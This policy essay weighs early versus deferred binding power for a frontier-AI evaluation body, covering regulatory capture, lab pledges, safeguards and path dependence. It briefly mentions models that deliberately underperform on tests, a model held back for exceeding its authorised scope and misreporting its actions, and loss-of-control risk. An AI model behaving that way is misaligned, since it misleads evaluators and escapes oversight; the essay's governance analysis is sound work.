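The regulator could avoid depending on one score by assuming that any model near the frontier has dangerous abilities and asking the developer to show that its protections work. Disputes over whether a model can work for 11 hours or 270 would then matter less. OpenAI already does something similar. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and bases the case for releasing them on safeguards.

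This approach also helps if a model deliberately underperforms. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an example safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use) whose controls don't depend on an estimate of what the AI agent can do. They check the code the agent produces, and the physical safeguards work the same way however capable it is. The organiser writing for METR likewise wants companies to have safeguards ready before a trial proves they are needed, because good ones probably take months to build.

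The regulator would still have to assess each danger separately, because excellent protection against cyberattacks would not make up for poor protection against biological misuse. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* warns against averaging the evidence into a single risk score, because strong evidence on one point can hide a serious weakness on another.

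Safeguards need separate tests, and a safeguard can still fail after extensive testing, as one of Fable 5's did. The developer of a closed model can repair a safeguard after release, so a regulator could grant a provisional pass and withdraw it if the safeguards failed. If the model is open, users can remove its safeguards by retraining the weights, so the regulator would have to judge the model by its capabilities. Capability tests are weakest at showing that a model is safe, and the regulator could not undo a mistaken pass.

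## What is the case for giving the body binding power early?

Advocates of an early mandate argue that waiting for a mature system of independent evaluation would be worse than acting without one, even if most criticisms of today's evaluators are right. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) concedes that no such system exists yet, but still proposes that governments gain the power to block dangerous models.

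### Who wants an early mandate

The idea is older than the current bills. In 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues discussed licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* as one way for governments to enforce safety standards on frontier models. They considered self-regulation an important first step but thought governments would eventually have to intervene.

Dario Amodei previously preferred laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures and test results, but by June 2026 he had changed his mind. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and calls for regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the agency that certifies American aircraft. Outside testers would examine every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the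 other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

The essay argues for an early mandate, and Axios summarised Amodei's position as a power to block models "from Day 1". Anthropic's framework, published alongside the essay, is more cautious. It says policymakers could also begin with a lighter-touch approach and revisit it as evaluators mature. The framework offers several ways to restrain the agency. One is to make it go to court, as Anthropic's draft bill did in October. Another is to let it act only on listed violations, such as a missing report, an evaluator with a conflict of interest, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk.

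Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory reviews by the NSA. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt models that pose catastrophic risks, according to Lau and colleagues. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's June plan for federal regulation, by contrast, could not block a release.

These advocates emphasise different things, but their case comes down to five premises.

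### 1. Dangerous models may arrive before independent capacity does

Congress can take several years to pass a law. Amodei expects systems that he compares to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if AI keeps improving with computing power for another year or two. In his warning about open-source models, described earlier, Demis Hassabis gave a period of 18 months.

Other forecasts are much later. The median expert in a survey published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026 expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluation body becomes independent in 2031. If Amodei's systems arrive in 2028, withholding binding power until the body is independent means it can only give advice about them for three years. If the median expert is right, the body will be ready 19 years before artificial general intelligence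 arrives.

But the two forecasts concern different events. The survey's definition requires AI to outperform the great majority of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A model could help someone attack a power grid without meeting that standard. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that both models OpenAI released in November reached the company's "critical" level for cyber risk and its "high" level for biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the company's first public model to reach "high" for AI self-improvement. If those ratings are right, the models that a gate is meant for are already on sale, and a forecast that general intelligence is far off is not very reassuring.

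A critic could reply that early rules tend to target the wrong dangers. Amodei himself made this argument about 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. He warns that under a fixed list of requirements, a company could easily put 95% of its compliance effort into things that turn out to matter very little, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. He says Anthropic has had this problem several times with its own voluntary policies, which are much easier to change than a law.

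Amodei answers that the risks have since become clear enough to regulate. This is convincing for cyberattacks, where models have found serious flaws in widely used software, but less so for biology. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But the tests were not strong evidence that the risk was high, either. Amodei says only that biological risks "may soon follow". A law could name the four risks and let the agency update the tests, which would make the rules less likely to become outdated but give the agency more discretion.

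### 2. Voluntary commitments give way when they become costly

The main example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023, which set capability thresholds and the safeguards a model would need at each one. Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, but it dropped this pledge on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's explanation is that risk depends on what every developer does. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

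Anthropic had two other reasons. It found that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it thought one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. It cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

Two narrower promises to delay remain, both for models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. Anthropic will delay such a model if the company has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and its own are worse. Neither promise applies if Anthropic lacks a significant lead and a relevant competitor lacks strong safeguards, although Anthropic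 says it would still strongly consider pausing.

Anthropic arguably broke no firm commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote in the old version that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same thresholds without equivalent ones. They add that the company did not weaken any safeguard already in place. Anthropic also changed the pledge because it expected keeping it to become a burden, which had not yet happened.

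These points make Anthropic look better, but they don't make voluntary pledges more reliable. A pledge gives the public little protection if the company can revise it just before it becomes hard to keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi concludes that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments". Williams and Freund are more sympathetic and prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. But they argue that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation. Amodei did push harder for it in his June essay.

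OpenAI's conduct that autumn is better evidence against the premise. The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September and briefly paused training of its most capable systems. It released a successor nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). No law required OpenAI to hold back the model or pause training, and it was competing closely with Anthropic at the time.

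So companies do sometimes hold back even when it hurts their business. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons, because it said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what it had done, and customers would dislike both faults. A harder case would be a model that customers love but that also helps a few people make weapons. OpenAI also decided for itself when the problem was fixed. The episode weakens the claim that voluntary restraint always fails, but it doesn't show that the public can count on it.

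### 3. Power produces capacity

An evaluation body could wait a long time for independence if nothing forces the labs to cooperate. A law could compel access, raise a levy that no lab can withhold, and make evaluation a secure career. Anthropic would require each large developer to engage an independent evaluator within six months of enactment. The government could pay evaluators directly or through a common industry fund, rate their work, and assign the best ones to developers at random. Random assignment would stop labs from shopping for a lenient evaluator.

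If Congress passed such a law in March 2027, every developer it covered would need an evaluator by September. The existing nonprofits would struggle to meet that demand, but guaranteed demand would give people a reason to start new organisations. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic considered broader outside review infeasible because no well-established organisations existed to do it. They suggest that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them. A legal duty on every large lab would presumably help more.

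Most of these benefits don't require the power to block releases. Congress could compel access, impose a levy and make evaluations mandatory while leaving each lab free to release what it liked. Legal authority also doesn't guarantee staff. When Gottheimer called for mandatory model reviews in November, he also urged lawmakers to check whether the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which already has a mandate to help protect critical systems, had enough people and money. MeriTalk reports that Senate appropriators were proposing more than $60 million for the agency to fill critical positions.

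A blocking power could give labs a stronger reason to cooperate. Under Anthropic's framework, it is a violation if the evaluator lacks the time or access to do a review properly. Suppose an evaluator needs 20 days with a model and gets four. Under a voluntary arrangement, it can complain in its report, but under the framework the agency could prohibit the lab from deploying further models until the lab corrected the problem. The agency wouldn't need to know whether the model was dangerous to impose this penalty, because it could count the days the evaluator was given.

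A body that still depends on the labs could use this kind of power competently, though having the power would not give it skilled testers. Some older regulators gained expertise after they gained power, but this one would have to compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world.

### 4. A common duty removes the penalty on the careful firm

A lab that spends an extra month on tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. If the law requires both labs to run the tests, the careful lab no longer risks losing customers for that reason. A simple game-theoretic model shows when this works.

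Two firms each choose whether to test a model fully or rush it out. The payoffs in the table are invented, with Firm A's listed first.

| | Firm B tests fully | Firm B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A tests fully** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Firm A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by testing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by testing. A does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both rush and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it matches Anthropic's account of why it gave up its pledge.

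A regulator could impose a penalty of 2 on a firm it catches rushing. If it detects rushing with probability *p*, a firm that rushes while the other tests can expect 4 − 2*p*, which is less than the 3 it would get from full testing only if *p* is above one half. If both firms rush, each can expect 1 − 2*p*, which is less than the 0 it would get from full testing under the same condition. Full testing is therefore the better choice only if the regulator detects rushing more than half the time.

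At a detection rate of 60%, a firm that rushes while the other tests expects a payoff of 2.8 and would do better to test. At 40%, it expects 3.2, so both firms still rush, as they did without a regulator, but each now averages 0.2 instead of 1.

A legislature could try to compensate with a heavier penalty. In this game the detection rate *p* has to exceed 1 divided by the penalty *F*, so a penalty of 10 would deter rushing even if the regulator caught only 11% of rushed releases. A heavy penalty works less well, however, if the regulator also punishes careful firms by mistake. If the chance of that mistake is *q*, testing is the better choice only when *F*(*p* − *q*) is greater than 1. With a penalty of 2, a regulator that catches 60% of rushed releases and wrongly punishes 15% of careful ones deters nobody, because 2 × 0.45 is only 0.9. No penalty is large enough to deter rushing if the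 regulator can't tell careful firms from careless ones.

This limits the argument for giving power to a body with little capacity, though less than it might seem, because checking whether a firm tested a model is easier than checking whether the model is safe. An inspector can look at records, staff time and the access outsiders received. But a firm could learn to produce good records of shallow tests, and the inspector would need expertise to notice.

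The game also treats each release as a single contest, whereas labs compete repeatedly. Suppose each lab tests until the other rushes, and then rushes in every later round. A lab that rushes gains 1 now and loses 2 in each round after that. If it values each round at least a third as much as the one before, it does better to keep testing, and no regulator is needed.

That only works if the firms can see what their rivals do. Anthropic's remaining promise to match careful competitors also depends on this, and Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether the promise applies. A public inspector could supply that information, which is a good argument for inspecting labs and publishing the results. But it supports the power to block market access only if publishing them isn't enough.

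A shared duty also restrains only the firms it covers, so a Chinese lab with few American customers could go on rushing. Amodei wants democracies to coordinate their rules and gradually draw other countries in, which would take longer than passing an American law.

### 5. The political opportunity may pass

Amodei wrote in June that evidence of the risks, early economic effects and a public backlash had made policymakers unusually willing to act. The November elections seemed to support him. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

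Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that they plan many bills on AI systems and data centres. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards and independent audits before release. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills.

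Getting enough votes is still a problem. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so 56 Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto by President Trump, who will be in office until January 2029, would take two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted and no Democrat defected, that would require about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. National Law Review says many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle, but gives better odds to children's online safety and chip export controls.

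Democrats also disagree among themselves about licensing, charters, liability and taxes, and they haven't settled which committee should handle AI. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, had not ruled out a special panel, but that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions. The voters' mandate is also less clear than the exit poll suggests. The poll question combined AI with data centres, and voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, so some may care more about electricity bills than about tests for frontier models.

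Congress has a narrow opportunity to legislate despite the risk of a veto. Sponsors could attach an AI measure to a defence or spending bill that the president needs to sign, and several of the current bills have Republican co-sponsors.

Even so, Congress could pass a law soon but defer the body's blocking power until somebody certifies that the body is independent. Advocates of an early mandate can fairly reply that a hostile administration could refuse to ever issue the certificate, and that labs wanting to avoid regulation would have a reason to keep the body dependent on them. To stop an early mandate, opponents would have to repeal it or cut off the body's funding, and either would be more visible than leaving a certificate unsigned.

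### Which premises carry the most weight

The case depends mainly on the first two premises. Congress could build the body first and give it power later if dangerous models were decades away or if labs would reliably hold them back. Neither assumption looks safe, because OpenAI rates models already on sale as critical cyber risks and Anthropic has withdrawn the pledge that would have made it pause.

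The other three premises are weaker reasons for early power over releases specifically. A law could provide access, money and careers without letting the body block releases. The common duty changes the firms' behaviour only if the regulator can tell careful firms from careless ones, which takes some capacity. The political opportunity is a reason to legislate soon, whatever start date the law sets.

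The first two premises justify giving someone the power to stop a release when the evidence is clear, for example when a tester has watched a model break into a network or a lab has refused to let testers in. They give much weaker support to a rule that makes every frontier model wait for approval, because current tests are poor at showing that a model is safe.

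## What is the case for waiting until the body is independent?

Supporters of a deferred mandate can agree that frontier models are dangerous. They argue that a body that still relied on the labs would make bad decisions, and that bad decisions do more damage when they have legal force. No bill in Congress takes this approach. But Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warned in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) that hurried proposals to regulate AI may "distract, fail, or backfire", and some much older research on regulators suggests the same. The argument has five premises.

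### 1. A gate that runs the labs' tests certifies the labs' own judgement

In the earlier invented example, a second test that shared the lab's blind spots cut the share of dangerous models that got through from 30% to only 25.8%. But a body that controls market access also issues official clearances, which may make people less careful. A hospital, for example, might give a cleared model access to patient records it would otherwise have withheld.

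Suppose customers' own precautions prevent half the harm that dangerous models would otherwise do, and clearance makes customers a little less careful. The last column below shows the remaining harm as a share of the harm the models would do if nobody tested them or took precautions.

| | Dangerous models that get through | Harm that customers prevent | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lab's tests only** | 30% | 50% | 15% |
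| **Dependent body, customers relax slightly** | 25.8% | 40% | 15.5% |
| **Independent body, customers relax slightly** | 9% | 40% | 5.4% |
| **Independent body, customers take no precautions** | 9% | 0% | 9% |

If the body depends on the labs, a small drop in customers' care more than cancels the benefit of the extra test, whereas an independent body leaves the public better off even if customers stop taking precautions altogether. The second row is only a possibility, because nobody knows how much real customers would relax.

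Clearance can also become a legal defence. In a negligence suit, a jury deciding whether the developer took reasonable care may treat an official clearance as evidence that it did. A legislature can go further and write the defence into law, as the 2025 text of California's SB 813 would have done for some lawsuits against certified developers.

Federal approval can even override the state law a victim is suing under. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a catheter barred an injured patient's state-law claims about its safety. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court had let similar claims proceed over a pacemaker that regulators had cleared through a shorter procedure, which mainly checked that it was equivalent to devices already on sale.

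An advocate of an early mandate could reply that Congress can deny clearance any legal effect. The pacemaker case also suggests that courts give less weight to a shallow review.

These are good answers as far as the courts are concerned, but Congress can't order customers to ignore a clearance. The labs would also have good reason to ask for legal protection in return for accepting control over market access. Congress would find it harder to refuse if the tests couldn't be run without the labs' cooperation.

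### 2. A regulator that needs its subjects drifts toward their view

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, the Chicago economist George Stigler concluded that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which "is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Companies have good reason to want to use the state's power to coerce people, since even the largest company can't lawfully do so itself. Most voters have little reason to study a rule that costs each of them a few dollars, but the industry that gains from it will study it closely.

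A regulator can also come to favor the industry it regulates without being paid to. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroads' regulator. Olney called its supervision "almost entirely nominal" and expected it to side with the railroads more as it got older. Scholars have often quoted the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that it proves only that one lawyer with a stake in the outcome predicted capture.

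Carpenter and Moss think people conclude far too easily that a regulator has been captured. Stigler inferred a regulation's purpose from who gained by it, but almost any regulation makes somebody richer, so anyone looking for winners will nearly always find them. To show capture, Carpenter and Moss ask for three things: an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn, a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's, and deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused much of the shift.

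It would be hard to show that a lab's pressure had led an AI evaluation body to act against the public interest. Suppose the body blocks models that complete more than 20 of 100 simulated break-ins, then raises the limit to 40 after a lab objects. An investigator would have to explain why the limit of 20 served the public better and show that the lab's pressure caused the change. The lab would say that the original limit had been a mistake, and it would hold much of the evidence.

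Some drift would not count as capture under a definition that requires intent. For example, METR sometimes avoided making unflattering claims about labs to protect its relationships with them, without any lab needing to ask.

Even proven capture may not justify waiting. Moss and Carpenter distinguish weak capture, in which regulation serves the public less well than it could, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the regulation. They think most regulators, perhaps all, are weakly captured, and suspect that strong capture is much rarer. ProMarket similarly argues that capture alone rarely justifies dismantling a whole regulatory regime. If control of market access by a weakly captured body is better than no control, Congress should grant the body that power and guard against the labs' influence.

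Supporters of waiting can reply that a failure to prove capture doesn't show that a regulator is free of it. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review in New Rambler Review, calls the Carpenter and Moss definition "exceptionally demanding", and Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss some cases. Supporters can also argue that the labs would gain more by influencing a body that could stop a release than by influencing one that could only publish a report. Binding power would therefore make capture more attractive when the body was least able to resist it.

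### 3. Incumbents can shape the rules to keep rivals out

Stigler argued that American oil refiners had obtained import quotas instead of seeking cash from the Treasury because they would have had to share the cash with every new refiner it attracted. He proposed that any industry with enough political power will try to control who can enter it. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

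Technical limits can also protect established firms from competition, but less visibly. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. The number of stations could hardly have affected the danger to the roads. A computing threshold or a list of required tests could likewise reflect the business plans of established labs more than the danger of a model.

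Certification and continuous audits have high fixed costs that raise barriers to entry, according to *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026). If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.2% of revenue for a lab with $10 billion in revenue and 20% for a rival with $100 million. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's view that established companies handle the cost of US drug approval far better than small innovators do, and that the 2010 banking reforms drove many smaller banks out of the market.

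The rules can have this effect even if their supporters are sincere. R Street Institute, a think tank, applies the "Bootlegger and Baptist" theory to AI safety rules. The name refers to bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because the bans increased their own sales.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, made the best-known version of this charge in September 2026, just after Dario Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that rival labs could discuss slowing down. Ferguson said that companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him as saying that "Regulation plus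 antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He didn't name Anthropic and said that he was giving his personal opinion.

Ferguson was objecting to the combination of control over market access and an antitrust exemption, and an evaluation body doesn't need an exemption to test models. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, says legitimate cooperation on safety doesn't need one either. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, has suggested much the same and offered to meet any lab with a concern. Congress could therefore let an evaluation body control market access without granting the exemption.

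Controls on market access also don't always favour the largest firms. Stigler's own figures show that the smallest refiners received import quotas worth 11.4% of their daily oil use, against 3.8% for the largest, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. The FRONTIER Act would likewise reserve its deeper assessments for the largest developers. In August, Ferguson himself called competition among developers of large language models "pretty ferocious", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He saw the biggest competitive risks in the supply of chips, power and construction.

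An exemption for small firms protects a start-up only until it becomes a serious rival. A cautious reviewer would also treat open models more strictly, because nobody can recall them after release. Stricter treatment may be right, but the public would have more reason to trust that judgment if the reviewer hadn't taken its advice from labs that sell closed models.

Waiting would solve only part of this problem, because an independent body could still demand tests that small companies can't afford. Who sets the thresholds matters most. A proposal published by the Council on Foreign Relations would bar the use of AI companies' money to pay for defining "safe" and "tested". A legislature could adopt that rule no matter when the body began controlling market access.

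### 4. An early public mistake can discredit the body

In the invented example, two dangerous models arrive each year and the gate catches 70% of them. If the results are independent, the body has a 49% chance of catching both models in its first year, but only a 12% chance of catching all six in its first three. If the gate caught 95% of dangerous models, the chance of catching all six would be 74%. A delay that improved the gate that much would make an early miss much less likely, although not every miss would cause harm that the public noticed.

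The Council on Foreign Relations paper raises the concern that a badly designed body would need rebuilding after its "first crisis of confidence". But it says the open questions about the body's design "are not reasons to delay", and calls for the design to be settled at the outset.

Regulators, or at least their powers, have survived very public failures. The Securities and Exchange Commission missed Bernard Madoff's fraud and still polices American markets. After the Gulf oil spill of 2010, a columnist quoted by Carpenter and Moss called the offshore drilling regulator "a rubber stamp for BP". The government broke up that agency but gave its powers to successors. A scandal can therefore destroy a regulator without ending public demand for its work.

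A new AI body would have fewer defenders than a decades-old agency, and a hostile president could use its first mistake as a reason to close it. An advisory body could make the same mistake by finding no serious danger in a model that later hurt people. It would share the blame with the lab that chose to release the model, but its reputation would still suffer. So it is plausible that an early error would harm the body, but much less plausible that the body could never recover.

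### 5. A small staff becomes a queue

Suppose a proper review takes one team 20 working days and labs release 40 frontier models a year. Reviewing them all would take 800 team-days. If the body has two teams that each work 230 days a year, it has 460 team-days, enough for 23 reviews. It can leave the other 17 models waiting, or it can cut each review to 11.5 days and get through all 40. Labs with a finished model to sell would press for shorter reviews. If the law treated a model as approved once a review deadline passed, models at the back of the queue could pass without any review.

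Stigler cites research that found natural gas sold across state lines to be 5 to 6 percent more expensive than gas sold within a state, because of the administrative costs and delays of federal reviews. This is evidence that slow reviews raise prices for customers, but not that reviewers lower their standards under pressure, which the premise requires.

The obvious remedy is to add two more teams, which would bring the total to 920 team-days. Reviews can also be rushed when release doesn't depend on approval. SecureBio, for example, got only four days with GPT-6 Astra under a voluntary agreement. A body that could suspend models without having to approve them would have no queue of releases to clear.

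Supporters of waiting can answer that qualified teams are hard to find, and that Congress might give the body a duty to evaluate models and then fail to fund it. This is a fair objection to requiring approval from a body with a small staff, but a weak one to giving that body an emergency power to stop a model.

### Those who want a gate later and those who want none

People who oppose any gate often use the same premises as supporters of waiting. But they would not give the body power over releases even once it could judge a model without the labs' help.

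Ferguson seems to belong with the opponents. In *Prepared Remarks of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he cited Stigler on how incumbents use regulation against rivals, and said that antitrust officials should generally act after they have evidence of harm. He conceded that this would miss some problems but preferred it to the "costly dragnet effect" of rules made in advance. Other opponents come from the industry. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg thinks labs already have strong incentives to move safely, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposes new AI regulation but says labs that can't contain their experiments should shut down.

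Acting after the harm is a poor way to handle an engineered disease, because no court can reverse the deaths and the damages could exceed everything the developer owns. It works well enough for false advertising, where a company can pay its customers back.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, oppose a gate on market access for a different reason. They argued against licensing in a 2023 essay, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, and developed their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They doubt that governments can keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands for long, because knowledge spreads and the cost of training a model to a given capability falls. Restrictions would also concentrate AI in a few companies, whose failures would then affect everyone. They favor resilience, which means making society better able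 to withstand misuse, whoever has the models. For cyberattacks, that includes helping defenders find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

A great advantage of resilience is that it works against foreign and open models, which American licensing cannot stop. But fixing the software behind hospitals and power grids takes time, and briefly delaying a dangerous release could give defenders more of it. A country can also pursue both resilience and licensing. The case against licensing is therefore strongest where it would slow defenders more than attackers, which will vary from one danger to another.

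Guha and colleagues are closer to those who would wait. They examined whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing were technically and institutionally feasible, and concluded that some proposals could fail while others could make the original problem worse. They see "a dangerous dynamic" when only a few self-interested companies understand the risks and legislators have to rely on them, and they want the government to improve its own understanding first. Opponents of licensing can also cite these findings. But if the main obstacle is the government's lack of knowledge, the government can learn more, which would strengthen the case for controlling market access.

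### A condition the labs could keep from being met

Deferring the body's mandate could easily become permanent. The body would gain control over market access only once it was independent, but it can't become independent without access to models. Unless it has a legal right to examine them, it depends on the labs' permission. A lab that opposed the mandate could therefore delay it by cooperating slightly less.

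The risk that a lab will withhold its help from an evaluator has already begun to look realistic in Britain. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the AI Security Institute, which Fladgate describes as a first for a major model and a break with two years of voluntary cooperation by most leading labs. The same month, a parliamentary committee called for the institute to be put on a statutory footing.

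Voluntary access would be unreliable even if most labs meant well. Suppose there are five frontier labs and each has an 80% chance of cooperating fully in any given year. The chance that all five cooperate is 33% in one year and less than 4% for three years in a row. The body would also learn least about a lab that refused, which might be the one with something to hide.

Supporters of waiting need to answer this by separating access from power over releases. The law would have to make every frontier lab give the body access to its models, internal records and staff from the start, while leaving the lab free to release what it liked. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act comes closest to this. Labs that refused access would need to face fines large enough to deter them. If the penalty were a ban on releasing the model, the body would already have some power over releases.

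Requiring labs to give the body access would not be enough. The body would also need a levy that labs couldn't withhold. Congress would have to define independence in terms that somebody could check, and choose a checker whom neither the labs nor the president controlled.

Waiting would still put the public at risk. The body might find that a model could help someone attack a power grid, but it could only report the finding. The government would then have to rely on tools such as the export controls it used against Fable 5, without a published standard for when to use them.

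### Where the case is strongest

The first premise is the strongest reason to wait, because a clearance based on the labs' own tests could leave people less safe than no clearance at all. The second supports it, because a body that relied on the labs would struggle to notice that its clearances were making people less safe. Barriers to entry, early mistakes and queues are real problems, but better thresholds, careful design and more staff would address them better than waiting would.

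The two stronger premises are mainly objections to requiring the body to approve each model. They are weaker objections to letting it stop a model when there is clear evidence of danger, because a stop order doesn't certify anything. Some customers might still assume a model was safe because nobody had stopped it, but the developer would have no certificate to show a court.

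## Would an early design become hard to change?

An early mandate is less risky if Congress can fix it later. An evaluation body that used the labs' tests for three years and then got better ones would be weak only temporarily. Supporters of waiting fear that it would still be using the labs' tests after ten years, and would have taken the place of a better body. They can draw on a large literature about how early choices persist.

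A process is path dependent if early choices affect how difficult or likely later ones are. Lock-in is the extreme case, in which a worse arrangement persists because changing it takes more money or effort than those able to change it will spend.

### Keyboards and urns

The standard example is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged his machine's keys so that the metal arms carrying the letters would jam less often. Remington began making the machine in the 1870s. By 1880 the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters, and inventors were already finding ways to avoid jams altogether. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was rapidly settling on QWERTY.

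David attributes QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and used Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the start. Employers wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the keyboard that employers owned, so each choice of QWERTY made the next one more likely. Retraining typists was expensive, but rival manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so the manufacturers switched to QWERTY. In the 1940s, US Navy experiments suggested that retraining typists on a newer layout would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work, but hardly anyone adopted the new layout.

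*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models the general case, in which each technology improves as more people adopt it. Chance events can then commit an economy to a technology that isn't the most efficient, and ordinary taxes or subsidies may not dislodge it.

A simple example of the mechanism is an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Each time a ball is drawn at random, it is returned with another of the same colour. The chance that the first ball is red is 1/2. If it is, the urn then holds two reds and a blue, so the chance of a second red is 2/3. After two reds, the chance of a third is 3/4. The probability of three reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4.

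After those three draws, four of the five balls are red. The expected share of red after the next draw is (0.8 × 5/6) + (0.2 × 4/6), which is again 0.8. The same holds at every later step, so the expected final share of red is 80%. Blue has only a 1 in 16 chance of ending with the majority. Three reds in a row matter far less later. If the urn already holds 50 balls of each colour, they raise red's share only to 51.5%.

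In this simple urn, the colours settle into a mixture that could have almost any proportions. David describes a stronger version, in which the leading colour's advantage keeps growing until it takes over completely. An evaluation body might likewise settle into a mixture of its own tests and the labs', or the labs' tests might displace all the others. No such body has existed long enough to show which is more likely.

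### What would hold an evaluation body in place

*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) applies these ideas to political institutions. It takes four causes of path dependence from Arthur: high set-up costs, learning through use, the benefits of doing what others do, and expectations about which option will win. All four would apply to an AI evaluation body.

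The set-up costs would include the labs' spending on compliance. Suppose a lab spends two years building software and training staff to produce evidence in the form the body requires. If the body then changed its requirements, much of that work would become worthless, so the lab might defend the old requirements even if it had originally opposed them. The private verifiers that the FRONTIER Act would license would have a similar reason to resist changes, because each would have built its business around the methods in its approved plan.

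The body's staff would also form habits. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compares an organisation's channels of information and its internal codes to durable capital, like a factory. Evaluators who had got their access by calling a friendly contact at each lab would write procedures that relied on those contacts, and teach these procedures to new staff. If the body later gained a legal right of access, the procedures would take time to change.

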